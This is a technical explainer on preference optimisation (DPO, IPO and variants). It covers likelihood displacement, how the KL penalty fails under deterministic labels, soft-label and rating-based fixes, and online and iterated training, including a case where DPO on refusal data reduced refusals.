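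| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

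The variants are separate tokens that differ only in capitalisation or a leading space. The fall from 0.96 to 0.27 was mostly harmless because the model still output a form of "yes". Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" was more damaging because it often made "Yes" much more probable.

The label in each of these runs was deterministic because one answer won the only comparison. But Razin and colleagues report similar results with IPO, which has a finite target for the gap. They also found displacement in models that skipped the initial fine-tuning.

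Their explanation starts with how a language model chooses a token. The model represents the text so far as a vector, and each possible next token has a vector of its own. The more closely the two vectors align, the more probable the token is. Training on a preference pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. This also raises the probability of any other token whose vector points in that direction.

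In a simplified example, suppose that the tokens' vectors lie on a single scale, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Favouring "No" over "Never" means moving up the scale, and "Yes" is further up than either. If the three answers start with probabilities of 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes", training changes them as follows:

| Log-ratio gap h | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes |
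|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.00001 | 0.99 |

At β = 0.1, a gap of 4 is the DPO optimum for a 60% preference, so even a slim majority for "No" over "Never" would make this model answer "Yes" almost every time.

### What deterministic labels add

The bag-of-words model of Fisch and colleagues, in which training on "a b" over "a c" shifts probability to "b b", makes it possible to vary the strength of the preference. Setting βh equal to the log-odds of the true preference gives the probability of "a b" at the DPO optimum, compared with 0.111 before training:

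| Preference for "a b" | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.132 | 0.113 |
| 0.9 | 0.00002 | 0.160 | 0.123 |
| 0.99 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.081 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.1, any preference above about 59% leaves "a b" less probable than before training, so displacement does not require deterministic labels. A large enough β prevents it for any preference below 100%. At β = 10, for example, even a 99% preference makes "a b" slightly more probable. With a deterministic preference, the probability of "a b" goes to zero at every β, and a large β only delays this.

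Fisch and colleagues point out that early stopping is a compromise, because stopping early enough to protect pairs of nearly identical responses may leave the model undertrained on pairs whose responses differ more.

### How training on refusals reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also found displacement in a realistic safety task, where they tried to make two models that already refused many unsafe requests refuse more. For each unsafe request in SORRY-Bench, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model classified each as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both were the same type, a reward model chose between them.

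After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training data rewarded compliance over refusal, so the drop was not the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training resembled preferring "No" to "Never". To measure this kind of similarity, Razin and colleagues devised the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response:

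CHES = (preferred sum) · (rejected sum) − (preferred sum) · (preferred sum)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A high score means the rejected response's vectors overlap strongly with the preferred one's, so lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the preferred one's.

In tests on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the higher a subset's scores were, the more its preferred responses fell in probability. In subsets with low scores, they rose. Two simpler measures failed to predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and a comparison of only their final internal vectors.

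In the safety task, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length. Training with DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. Adding a supervised term for the preferred response also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

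Every pair had a single label in all of these runs, so deterministic labels can't explain why some failed and others succeeded. For instance, DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from a range of models made the preferred responses more probable. Picking winners at random when both responses were of the same type also made little difference to the original result. The true preference for those pairs was then 50%, although each label looked certain. The harmful pairs differed from the useful ones in how similar their responses were, not in how much judges agreed. Several labels per pair might still have reduced the damage, because conflicting labels would have kept the gaps small.

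Displacement has other explanations. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on one pair also changes the probabilities of similar responses in other pairs, so a preferred response can become less likely because it resembles a rejected response in another pair. Im and colleagues attribute displacement to the cancellation of Z(x). *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) derives a condition that the penalty's divergence measure must meet to avoid displacement, but does not prove that meeting it is enough. These explanations are compatible, and none requires a deterministic preference.

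Displacement is most likely to do harm when few responses are acceptable. Probability taken from a correct proof will usually go to an incorrect one, whereas a polite greeting can be replaced by another polite greeting. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier findings that DPO tends to worsen performance in maths and reasoning.

### Some displacement is expected

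Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues defend a moderate fall in likelihood. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference policy. In that case,

average of ln(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This divergence averages over the reference policy's responses, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF averages over the trained policy's. Since the divergence can't be negative, the average log-ratio of the preferred responses can't rise above zero, and it falls as the policy moves away from the reference. If the reference policy splits evenly between two good answers and training changes the split to 80% and 20%, the average log-ratio is −0.22, even though the policy still gives only good answers.

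Their measurements fit this argument. As the average implicit reward of preferred responses fell on held-out data, the win rate first rose and then declined as the model over-optimised. But the argument depends on the initial fine-tuning, so it doesn't cover the displacement that Razin and colleagues found without it. It also doesn't imply that a shift from "No" to "Yes" is harmless, because an average log-ratio can't show where the probability went.

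Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, similarly found that neither a higher probability for preferred responses nor a larger margin over rejected ones reliably improved a model's answers. They trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and used a reward model to compare their answers with those of other leading models. A curve with a peak fitted the relation between the probability of preferred responses and answer quality better than a straight line did, with about 25% less error.

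A slightly lower likelihood was associated with more varied answers and better results on new prompts, and a higher one with better recall of facts. In the 7-billion-parameter runs on UltraFeedback, quality under DPO and IPO could decline after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through one pass over the data, while the margin was still large. As with the Reddit summaries, IPO's finite target did not rule out over-optimisation.

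### Training on one-sided preferences

The experiments so far used ordinary datasets or a single prompt. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer deliberately made the preference one-sided. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with two answers that represent opposite ends of a cultural value. For example, the choice between planning a trip in detail and keeping the itinerary open reflects attitudes to uncertainty.

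They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with DPO towards one end of each of six values, then separately towards the other end, which gave 12 runs for each β. The answer from the chosen side was preferred in every pair. Each run used 219 questions with the answers in both orders, or 438 pairs, and passed through them three times. The values of β were 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. (The paper reports the inverse of β, so its largest value is the weakest penalty.)

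On held-out questions, the trained models chose the trained side almost every time at all four values of β. But β strongly affected whether they could still take the other side. Dierking and colleagues counted a model as steerable on a question if it chose whichever side the prompt told it to take. They also tested whether the model could recognise which answer matched a described view. In both tests, the models succeeded on more than 80% of questions at β = 2, but on fewer than 25% at β = 0.05.

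So β still had some effect even with perfectly one-sided labels. This is expected when training stops after 1,314 examples, and it doesn't show that a finite optimum exists. With longer training, the models might have lost their steerability at β = 2 as well.

The near-total shift in default answers is also weaker evidence that the penalty failed than it looks. The measure records only which answer is more probable, so a probability of 51% counts the same as one of 99.99%. If a model starts evenly split between two answers, even a tiny shift toward the preferred one determines which is recorded. Dierking and colleagues did not report the KL divergence, and they ran each configuration only once. They also had no DPO comparison group with mixed labels, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from the labels being unanimous.

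The same study did vary agreement in RLHF, using a Llama 3.1 model. Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% or 45% of the questions before training the reward models. The table gives the share of held-out questions on which the policy then chose the majority's side:

| Labels favouring the trained side | β = 0.2 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
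| 55% | 47% | 70% |

With a very weak penalty, a 75% majority had the same effect as unanimity. Reward models trained on 75% majorities ranked the majority's preferred answer higher on nearly all the questions, so the policy received much the same signal as it did with unanimous labels. Disagreement limited the shift only when the labels were close to evenly split.

At β = 0.2, RLHF left the policy's choices balanced on average even when the labels were unanimous, whereas DPO at the same β shifted them almost completely. This fits Azar and colleagues' explanation that an underfitted reward model protects the policy. The reward models trained for only six or seven steps, and the typical reward difference after unanimous training was between 0.08 and 0.50. But the comparison isn't clean, because the two methods used different base models. The RLHF policies at β = 0.2 also gave only 41% of their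 next-token probability to the two answer letters, which makes their choices harder to interpret.

### Other tests of label agreement

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares binary labels with soft labels, which record the estimated probability that one response is preferred to the other. Training with soft labels consistently gave better responses, which the paper attributes to less over-optimisation. This is the most direct evidence that binary labels do harm in practice.

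The gain from soft labels may come mostly from weaker training on doubtful pairs, so it does not show that an infinite target causes the harm. The paper's method combines the two responses' probabilities in a weighted geometric average, which amounts to replacing βh in the DPO loss with β(2p − 1)h, where p is the soft label. At p = 0.6, the initial push on the gap is one fifth as strong as at p = 1, but the loss still falls forever as the gap grows, unless p is exactly one half. Averaging the losses for the two possible labels instead gives a finite optimum. This alternative fitted the preference probabilities much better but produced worse responses.

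*RA-DPO* (2026) used a sexism-detection task in which six annotators had labelled each example. DPO scored about three points lower when trained on a random sample of unanimous examples than on a random sample of the whole pool, which included disputed ones. The loss disappeared when the selection preserved the original mix of agreement levels. Removing only the evenly split examples did not help. Choosing unanimous examples makes the preferences more deterministic, but it also narrows the range of cases a model trains on, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

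*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tracks the reward margin during DPO training on data with conflicting opinions. The margin rose for pairs that reflected the majority's view, but stayed negative and kept falling for pairs that reflected the minority's. The paper treats this as a failure to serve the minority, but it is also the expected result of minimising the loss when the two groups disagree about the same responses. With a 70% majority, the loss is lowest at a margin of +0.85 for the majority's label and −0.85 for the minority's. A negative minority margin is a sign of a problem with the loss itself only if it falls well below this optimum.

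### What to measure during training

Since the loss and accuracy can improve while the responses get worse, a developer needs several other measurements:

| Measurement | How to obtain it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reward margin | Average βh on training and held-out pairs | It keeps growing after quality has stopped improving |
| Log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses | Record each separately, with the reference policy's values | The preferred responses fall steeply |
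| KL divergence | Generate new responses and average ln(π/π_ref) | It keeps growing while quality falls |
| Held-out quality | Have people, a judge model or a program assess new responses | It drops below an earlier checkpoint |
| Entropy and total probability of the ten likeliest tokens | Calculate both at each position in held-out preferred responses | Entropy starts to fall, or total probability shrinks |

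The judges' agreement gives a rough idea of how large the reward margin should be. For the Reddit labellers, a typical preference of 83% corresponds to a margin of about 1.6. A much larger average margin on the training pairs suggests that the policy is fitting individual labels. This check doesn't work for pairs such as correct and incorrect proofs, because the true preference is 100% and no finite margin corresponds to it.

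The two log-probabilities show whether the margin grew while both responses became less probable. If so, the developer should look at what the model now writes instead. Shi and colleagues found that the ten most likely tokens can give an early indication. While the preferred response loses probability, the entropy over these tokens may rise at first, because the response's tokens are still the most likely but their lead is shrinking. If the entropy then falls, other tokens have probably become more likely. If the total probability of the ten tokens falls, the model's choices are becoming more random, and it may switch languages in the middle of an answer.

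A few hundred prompts are enough to check the KL divergence regularly, but they should include the kinds that matter most. An average over ordinary requests could easily miss a collapse in refusals of unsafe ones, so a developer working on safety should measure the refusal rate directly. Testing only the final model can also miss the best checkpoint, which came about three quarters of an epoch before the end of training in the Reddit experiments with a small β.

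## How does IPO keep the KL penalty working?

DPO fails on deterministic preferences because it rewards the log-odds of winning a comparison, which have no upper limit. Azar and colleagues criticised DPO for this and, in the same paper, proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which rewards the probability of winning instead. A probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty only has to outweigh a finite reward. In practice, IPO moves the log-ratio gap of each training pair towards 1/(2β), and reduces the gap if it exceeds that value. This fixes the failure on the pairs that judges compared, but IPO constrains the probabilities of other responses no more than DPO does.

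### A family of objectives

IPO belongs to a family of methods that maximise

average of Ψ(p(y preferred to y′)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here the policy generates y, y′ comes from a fixed distribution μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. Ψ sets how much the objective rewards a given probability that y is preferred to y′. Choosing Ψ(p) = ln(p/(1−p)) gives the log-odds objective, which has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

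For any Ψ, let g(y) be the average of Ψ over opponents. It takes the place of the reward, so the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) × e^(g(y)/β)

If Ψ only takes values between m and M, two responses can't differ in g by more than M − m. Training multiplies the odds between them by at most e^((M−m)/β), even if one of them wins every time. Raising β shrinks this factor towards 1 and moves the policy back towards the reference. Log-odds are unbounded, so they set no such limit.

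IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(p) = p, so M − m is 1. The odds can change by a factor of at most 1.1 at β = 10, 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A rise from 50% to 51% also counts as much as one from 98% to 99%, whereas under log-odds the second counts almost 18 times as much.

### From win rates to a loss on pairs

With the identity function, g(y) is simply the response's win rate against opponents from μ, written w(y) below. A developer could train a model to predict win rates and then run PPO, but that would bring back the costs that DPO removed. Azar and colleagues instead turn the formula for the best policy into a loss, as Rafailov and colleagues did. For the best policy, the log-ratio gap between any two responses is

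h(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′)) / β

so a suitable loss is the average squared error:

average of [h(y, y′) − (w(y) − w(y′))/β]²

This loss is zero at the best policy and has no other minimum, as long as μ and the reference policy can produce the same responses.

The win rates are unknown, because a dataset only records who won each comparison. Let I be 1 if y won and 0 if y′ won. The next step replaces the difference in win rates with I:

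average of [h(y, y′) − I/β]²

The errors from using I in place of the difference in win rates cancel over the whole dataset, though not for each pair. If the two responses in a pair are identical in quality, for example, their win rates differ by 0, but I averages ½. Write a(y) for ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h = a(y) − a(y′). Expanding the squares shows that the two losses differ only by a constant and in the term that multiplies h by the label, which is I in one loss and w(y) − w(y′) in the other. In the average of h × I, the first response contributes a(y) × w(y), and the second contributes −a(y′) × (1 − w(y′)), because y wins exactly when y′ loses. If both responses are independent draws from μ, the sum is the average of a(y) × (2w(y) − 1). The average of h × (w(y) − w(y′)) is the same, because the average win rate of μ against itself is ½.

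Finally, each comparison counts twice, once with the winner listed first (I = 1, gap h) and once with the loser first (I = 0, gap −h). The average of the two terms is

½ [(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

(h − 1/(2β))²

Calandriello and colleagues use an equivalent form that makes the role of β easier to see. Multiplied by β and without its constant, the loss is

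βh² − h

As the gap h grows from zero, the term −h lowers the loss at a constant rate of 1, while βh² raises it at a rate of 2βh. The two rates are equal at h = 1/(2β), so the loss is lowest there. The DPO loss has no term that raises it as the gap grows, so it keeps falling, though more and more slowly.

### When one of two responses always wins

Suppose a prompt has two responses, one of which always wins, and both μ and the reference policy choose them equally often. Half of the winner's opponents are copies of itself, so its win rate is ¾ and the loser's is ¼. The best gap is 1/(2β), and the winner's probability is σ(0.5/β). For a general preference probability p, the gap is (p − ½)/β:

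| Preference probability p | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.731 | 0.525 | 0.502 |
| 0.9 | 0.982 | 0.599 | 0.510 |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.620 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.512 |

Under IPO, raising p from 0.99 to 1 hardly changes the policy, whereas under DPO at β = 10 it raises the winner's probability from 0.613 to 1.

IPO also reaches its optimum in a reasonable time. Repeating the earlier calculation of the training path with the loss βh² − h gives

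h = (1 − e^(−4βt)) / (2β)

The gap covers 99% of the distance to its target by t = 0.12 when β = 10, and by t = 11.5 when β = 0.1. Training past these times changes almost nothing, so β determines where the policy ends up.

IPO's KL penalty can be weak even when it works. At β = 0.1, the winner gets 99.3% of the probability, which most people would call nearly deterministic. The same β also has a different effect in DPO than in IPO. For preferences near 50%, the log-odds are about 4 × (p − ½), so DPO's gap is about four times IPO's. *Generalized Preference Optimization* also notes that the logistic loss needs a larger β than the squared loss to restrain the policy equally.

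For long responses, IPO's penalty may be too strong at this β. Suppose every judge prefers the winner, but the loser's log-probability under the reference model is 30 higher than the winner's. With a gap of 5, the loser is still about 70 billion times as likely as the winner after training. β would have to be 1/60 to make the two equally likely.

### Several pairs at once

IPO's optimum also stays finite when pairs share parameters. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that if the policy's log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, apart from the normalising constant, IPO becomes ordinary linear regression:

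θ = (1/(2β)) × (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ1

Each row of X holds the winner's features minus the loser's, and 1 is a column of ones.

In the earlier example with length and politeness, DPO can keep lowering its loss by raising the two weights forever. The regression formula also raises both weights, but only to 1/(2β) for length and 1/β for politeness, where all four gaps equal their target.

In the three-response experiment in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c, Azar and colleagues found that IPO stayed near the reference when β was large. They plotted the learning curves without listing the final probabilities, but the loss determines where those curves should settle for a uniform reference policy:

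| β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.333 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.321 | 0.230 |
| 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |

They also report that IPO made c, a response that never won, gradually less likely as β fell. The dataset printed for that experiment never compares c with anything, so it can't produce either this result or the DPO one. If b had also beaten c once, c's probability under IPO would be 0.32 at β = 10, 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.003 at β = 0.1, which fits the reported result.

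IPO does not have this problem in the four-response experiment. The formula gives response 4 the highest probability at every β, with values of 0.78 at β = 0.1, 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.25 at β = 10. This agrees with the reported behaviour.

### One target for every pair

*Margin Adaptive DPO* criticises IPO for aiming for the same gap however strongly people prefer the winner. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the target βh = ½ corresponds to a 62% preference for the winner, so IPO exaggerates weaker preferences and understates stronger ones. The paper's alternative weights each pair using a reward model's estimate of the margin. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it produced better Reddit summaries than IPO.

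The objection holds for datasets with one label per pair, if the policy can fit each pair separately. But IPO sets a target gap for each label, so when labels for the same pair conflict, their targets average out. If 55% of judges prefer a response, the loss over many labels is lowest at a gap of 0.05/β, a tenth of the gap for a unanimous preference. A policy that generalises across similar pairs can get some of this averaging even when each pair has only one label.

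If every judge spots both a misspelt name and a dangerous error, IPO would not be able to distinguish them, however many labels it had. A win rate measures how many judges prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it, and the same is true of the Bradley–Terry model. Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as a special case of reward distillation in which the reward is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, so both errors would get the same target.

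### Probability can still go elsewhere

Like the DPO loss, the IPO loss depends on the policy only through h, so it controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not their sum. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* argues that the KL penalty therefore fails under IPO too, because real datasets almost never contain enough comparisons to determine the rest of the policy.

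The uniqueness theorem of Azar and colleagues avoids the problem by assuming full coverage, which preference data for language models never has. Consistent with this, IPO also made preferred responses less likely in the displacement experiments. IPO prevents infinite gaps, but controlling uncompared responses also requires something else, such as a penalty on sampled text.

### When an extra comparison narrows the gap

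Fisch and colleagues raise a subtler objection. Suppose judges prefer a to b and b to c. If they then also prefer a to c, IPO narrows a's lead over c, though one would expect the lead to grow.

With two comparisons, both gaps can reach the target of 1/(2β), so a ends up 1/β ahead of c. The third comparison, between a and c, has the same target, so the three can't all be met. The total squared error is smallest when the gaps between neighbours shrink to two thirds of the target, so a ends up only 2/(3β) ahead of c. Fisch and colleagues set the target at 1/β instead, so in their Proposition 7 the gap between a and c falls from 2/β to 4/(3β). The effect grows with the number of responses. For ten responses in a strict order, the best ends up 4.5/β ahead of the worst if only neighbours are compared, and 0.9/β ahead if every pair is compared.

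The narrower gap is correct under IPO's objective. With three equally common opponents, a wins 5/6 of the time and c wins 1/6, so the best gap is (5/6 − 1/6)/β = 2/(3β). The wider gap comes from leaving out the comparison of a with c, which breaks the assumption that both responses are independent draws from the same source.

This reply defends the objective, but a practical weakness remains. Two developers with the same β and the same judges can get gaps that differ by half, or by a factor of five with ten responses, because they collected different comparisons. Datasets that always pair a stronger model's response with a weaker one's also violate the assumption. IPO's targets stay finite on such data, but its solution is not necessarily the best policy for the objective Azar and colleagues derived it from.

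### Squared and logistic losses in training

The toy experiments could not show whether finite targets matter in a language model. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) provides a theory and a test. The theory relates a policy's error to the curvature of its loss, which measures how quickly the loss rises on either side of its minimum. If the loss is within ε of the minimum, the average squared error in the log-ratio gaps is at most 2ε/c, where c is the curvature. When the loss is flat, c is small, so the bound allows large errors even when training has almost finished.

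IPO's squared loss has a curvature of 2 with respect to βh everywhere. DPO's logistic loss has a curvature of σ(βh) × σ(−βh), which is 0.25 at the start of training, 0.045 at βh = 3, and keeps falling exponentially. The guarantee for DPO therefore becomes useless as the gaps grow, and nothing stops them from growing when preferences are deterministic.

The theory assumes that one policy fits every pair exactly, which is a weak assumption for IPO. With IPO's squared loss, this requires preference probabilities to equal ½ plus half the difference between two rewards. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A would have to beat C 130% of the time, which is impossible. Agarwal and colleagues concede that this model is less realistic than Bradley–Terry. They also assume that the data cover the best policy's responses.

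For the test, they trained a model with 770 million parameters on Reddit summaries and had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare its summaries with those of the starting model. Quality peaked after about 2,000 steps with both losses, then collapsed with the logistic loss but stayed at its peak with the squared loss. The log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell under both losses, but far more steeply under the logistic one.

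| Loss | β | Average gap h at the end | Curvature there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.1 | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2 |

Part of the difference in gaps comes from β. The target is 1/β in the form of the squared loss used here, so at β = 0.1 it would have been 10, still far below 73. The squared-loss run also ended well above its target of 2, so a finite target does not guarantee that a run settles on it.

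This is the clearest evidence that IPO's regularisation matters in a language model, and it fits the earlier finding that IPO drifted less than DPO on the same kind of data. But it comes from one small model on one task. Nobody varied how deterministic the preferences were, so the collapse could also be partly due to how the logistic loss treats pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. In other experiments, models trained with IPO have also declined in quality.

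### Letting the policy choose its own opponents

IPO maximises a win rate, so the response it favours depends on the opponents. Chen and colleagues prove that under any fixed choice of opponents, there are preferences for which IPO fails to put the best response first, even if that response beats every other one. Suppose response 1 beats both 2 and 3 51% of the time, and response 2 beats response 3 99% of the time. With equally common opponents, response 1 wins 51% of the time and response 2 wins 66%, so IPO favours response 2. It favours response 1 only if response 3 makes up less than about 2% of the opponents.

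IPO ranks responses correctly, whichever opponents they are compared with, if the preferences have a strong consistent order. This means that each response is preferred at least as strongly over a lower-ranked opponent as over a higher-ranked one. Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy this condition.

Calandriello and colleagues remove the fixed opponents altogether. In their online IPO, the current policy writes both responses to each prompt, and a trained preference model estimates the probability that each would win. The loss is the average of the IPO losses for the two possible labels, weighted by those probabilities. The policy stops changing when it is proportional to

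π_ref(y) × e^(w(y)/β)

where w(y) is now the win rate against the policy's own responses. Such a policy is the best reply to itself. In the language of game theory it is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The game has two players who each choose a policy and try to win comparisons, with a KL penalty for leaving the reference. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average update in online IPO points in the same direction as self-play, where a policy trains against a copy of itself. Online DPO generally lacks this link. With only two responses, the two methods share a solution only if judges are evenly split.

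When a policy is trained against its own samples, an answer's probability depends mostly on how often it beats the answers the policy produces most. In the example where a beats b and both beat c, online IPO at β = 0.1 gives a, b and c probabilities of about 0.987, 0.007 and 0.006. The probabilities of b and c are nearly equal because almost every opponent is a, and both lose to it. Offline IPO with equally common opponents made b almost 30 times as likely as c.

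Calandriello and colleagues trained 770-million-parameter models to summarise news articles, with three runs per method and PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO's summaries beat online DPO's 61% of the time and a reinforcement-learning baseline's 79% of the time. The 79% figure is inflated because, for every method except the baseline, they chose the checkpoint that did best against that fixed baseline. IPO-MD, a variant that samples from a mixture of the current and reference policies, did about as well as online IPO.

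The preference model supplies probabilities between 0 and 1, so online DPO also has finite targets in this experiment, and the win over DPO is not evidence about deterministic labels. In a more relevant test, a sweep over β, the two methods performed similarly at small β, but IPO's score against the baseline fell much faster at larger values, as expected if its penalty holds the policy closer to the reference. Training also took longer to reach its best performance under stronger penalties.

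### Repeated rounds can undo the penalty

Developers often train in rounds, using the latest policy as the reference for the next. Chen and colleagues show that IPO's penalty can then fail to constrain the policy across rounds, even though it works within each one.

If one of two responses always wins and β = 10, each round of IPO adds 0.05 to the winner's log-odds, whatever the mix of opponents. If the latest policy becomes the reference every round, nothing pulls the policy back towards the original reference, and after 100 rounds the winner has a probability of 0.993, the same as after one round at β = 0.1. Chen and colleagues prove that with a full refresh of the reference and a strict, strongly consistent order of preference, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top response.

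Keeping some weight on the original reference prevents complete collapse. If each new reference takes 90% of its log-probabilities from the latest policy and 10% from the original, the winner's probability in this example levels off at 0.622, as if β had been divided by ten.

IPO can also fail to settle when preferences form a cycle. With three responses that each beat the next 60% of the time, a reference fixed at equal probabilities, and all opponents drawn from the policy, IPO keeps circling when β is below about 0.06. The threshold for DPO was 0.23, about four times as high, which matches the fourfold difference between their gaps for mild preferences. If the reference is fully refreshed instead, IPO circles at every β unless it starts exactly at the balance point.

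Chen and colleagues saw both collapse and circling when they ran 3,000 rounds on preference tables built from HelpSteer ratings. They used a formula to update the probabilities of four responses directly and trained no language models, so the number of rounds either would take in a real pipeline is unknown.

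## What other changes limit the failure?

IPO and reward distillation both give the log-ratio gap a finite target. Most other remedies keep DPO's logistic loss and change the labels, add a penalty, combine several policies or alter the training schedule. When one response always wins, the gap has no finite optimum under this loss, and the loss also does not determine which other responses gain the probability removed from the losing one. Softer labels fix the first problem with almost no extra computation, but fixing the second requires a change that acts on the policy's probabilities for other responses.

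### Softer labels

The simplest change is to treat every label as slightly doubtful. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed this in November 2023 under the name conservative DPO. If ε is the assumed chance that a label is wrong, the loss in the form that Asadi and colleagues give is

−(1−ε) ln σ(βh) − ε ln σ(−βh)

It changes with the gap at a rate of −β × (1 − ε − σ(βh)), which is zero when the policy implies a preference of exactly 1 − ε:

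βh = ln((1−ε)/ε)

With ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is 2.2, so the best gap is 0.22 at β = 10, 2.2 at β = 1 and 22 at β = 0.1. A real 90% preference would produce the same gaps. The second term acts like the dissenting labels that a unanimous pair lacks, and β again controls the optimum.

With ε = 0.1, conservative DPO assumes a 10% chance that the label is wrong, which is false for a pair with a correct and an incorrect proof. This hardly matters at β = 0.1, where a gap of 22 still divides the odds of the wrong proof by more than three billion, but it matters a lot at β = 10, where the odds change by only a quarter. Conservative DPO also softens preferences that were already soft. If judges split 90 to 10 and the dataset records the split, ε = 0.1 lowers the target from 90% to 82%.

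Asadi and colleagues argue that IPO avoids the vanishing KL penalty only because it implicitly uses soft labels, and that the squared loss isn't needed. They are right about where the optimum lies, but when a pair overshoots it, IPO's pull back grows with the overshoot, while conservative DPO's never exceeds βε.

Neither loss controls the pair's total probability, so both responses can still become less probable, as under ordinary DPO.

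Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, looks similar and does the opposite. It assumes that random errors have made the labels less consistent than the judges' real preferences, and it corrects for them:

[−(1−ε) ln σ(βh) + ε ln σ(−βh)] / (1−2ε)

If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, the robust DPO loss averages out to the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels. It does this by replacing an observed win rate q with (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1, a win rate of 80% becomes 87.5%, and 90% becomes 100%. A win rate of 100% becomes 112.5%, which no policy can match, so the loss falls towards minus infinity as the gap grows. Ordinary DPO's gradient weight on a pair fades towards zero as the gap widens, but robust DPO's starts at 0.625 and levels off at 0.125. Robust DPO may suit data with a known error rate and several labels per pair, but it makes the failure worse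 on unanimous pairs.

### Scores and ties

Some datasets record how much better the winner was. UltraFeedback, for example, contains GPT-4's scores for each response. The simplest way to use a score gap Δ is to turn it into a soft label, σ(Δ), as Nvidia's RPO method does. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes three alternatives. In the table, c represents how much the developer trusts the scores, and V is the assumed variance of the errors in those scores.

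| Method | Loss for one pair | Best βh if the winner always wins |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Mismatch between σ(βh) and σ(Δ) | Δ |
| RDPO | −ln σ(βh − cΔ) | Infinite |
| RIPO | (βh − cΔ − ½)² | cΔ + ½ |
| ML-RDPO | −ln σ(βh) + (Δ − βh)²/(2V) | Just above Δ |

RDPO adds the score to the reward but still fits the label with the logistic loss, so a unanimous pair has no finite optimum. ML-RDPO adds a squared term that makes the optimum finite. At V = 0.01, the value Viano and colleagues used, that optimum lies within 0.01 of Δ.

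Scores give information about the size of a reward difference that would take many comparisons to learn. If two rewards differ by 10, the weaker response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so distinguishing a difference of 10 from one of 12 would take tens of thousands of labels on that pair. The known guarantees for methods that use only comparisons therefore require data that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Viano and colleagues prove that ML-RDPO's requirement grows only polynomially if the scores equal the true reward differences plus Gaussian noise. This is a strong condition, because a two-point difference on GPT-4's scale need not equal two units of log-odds.

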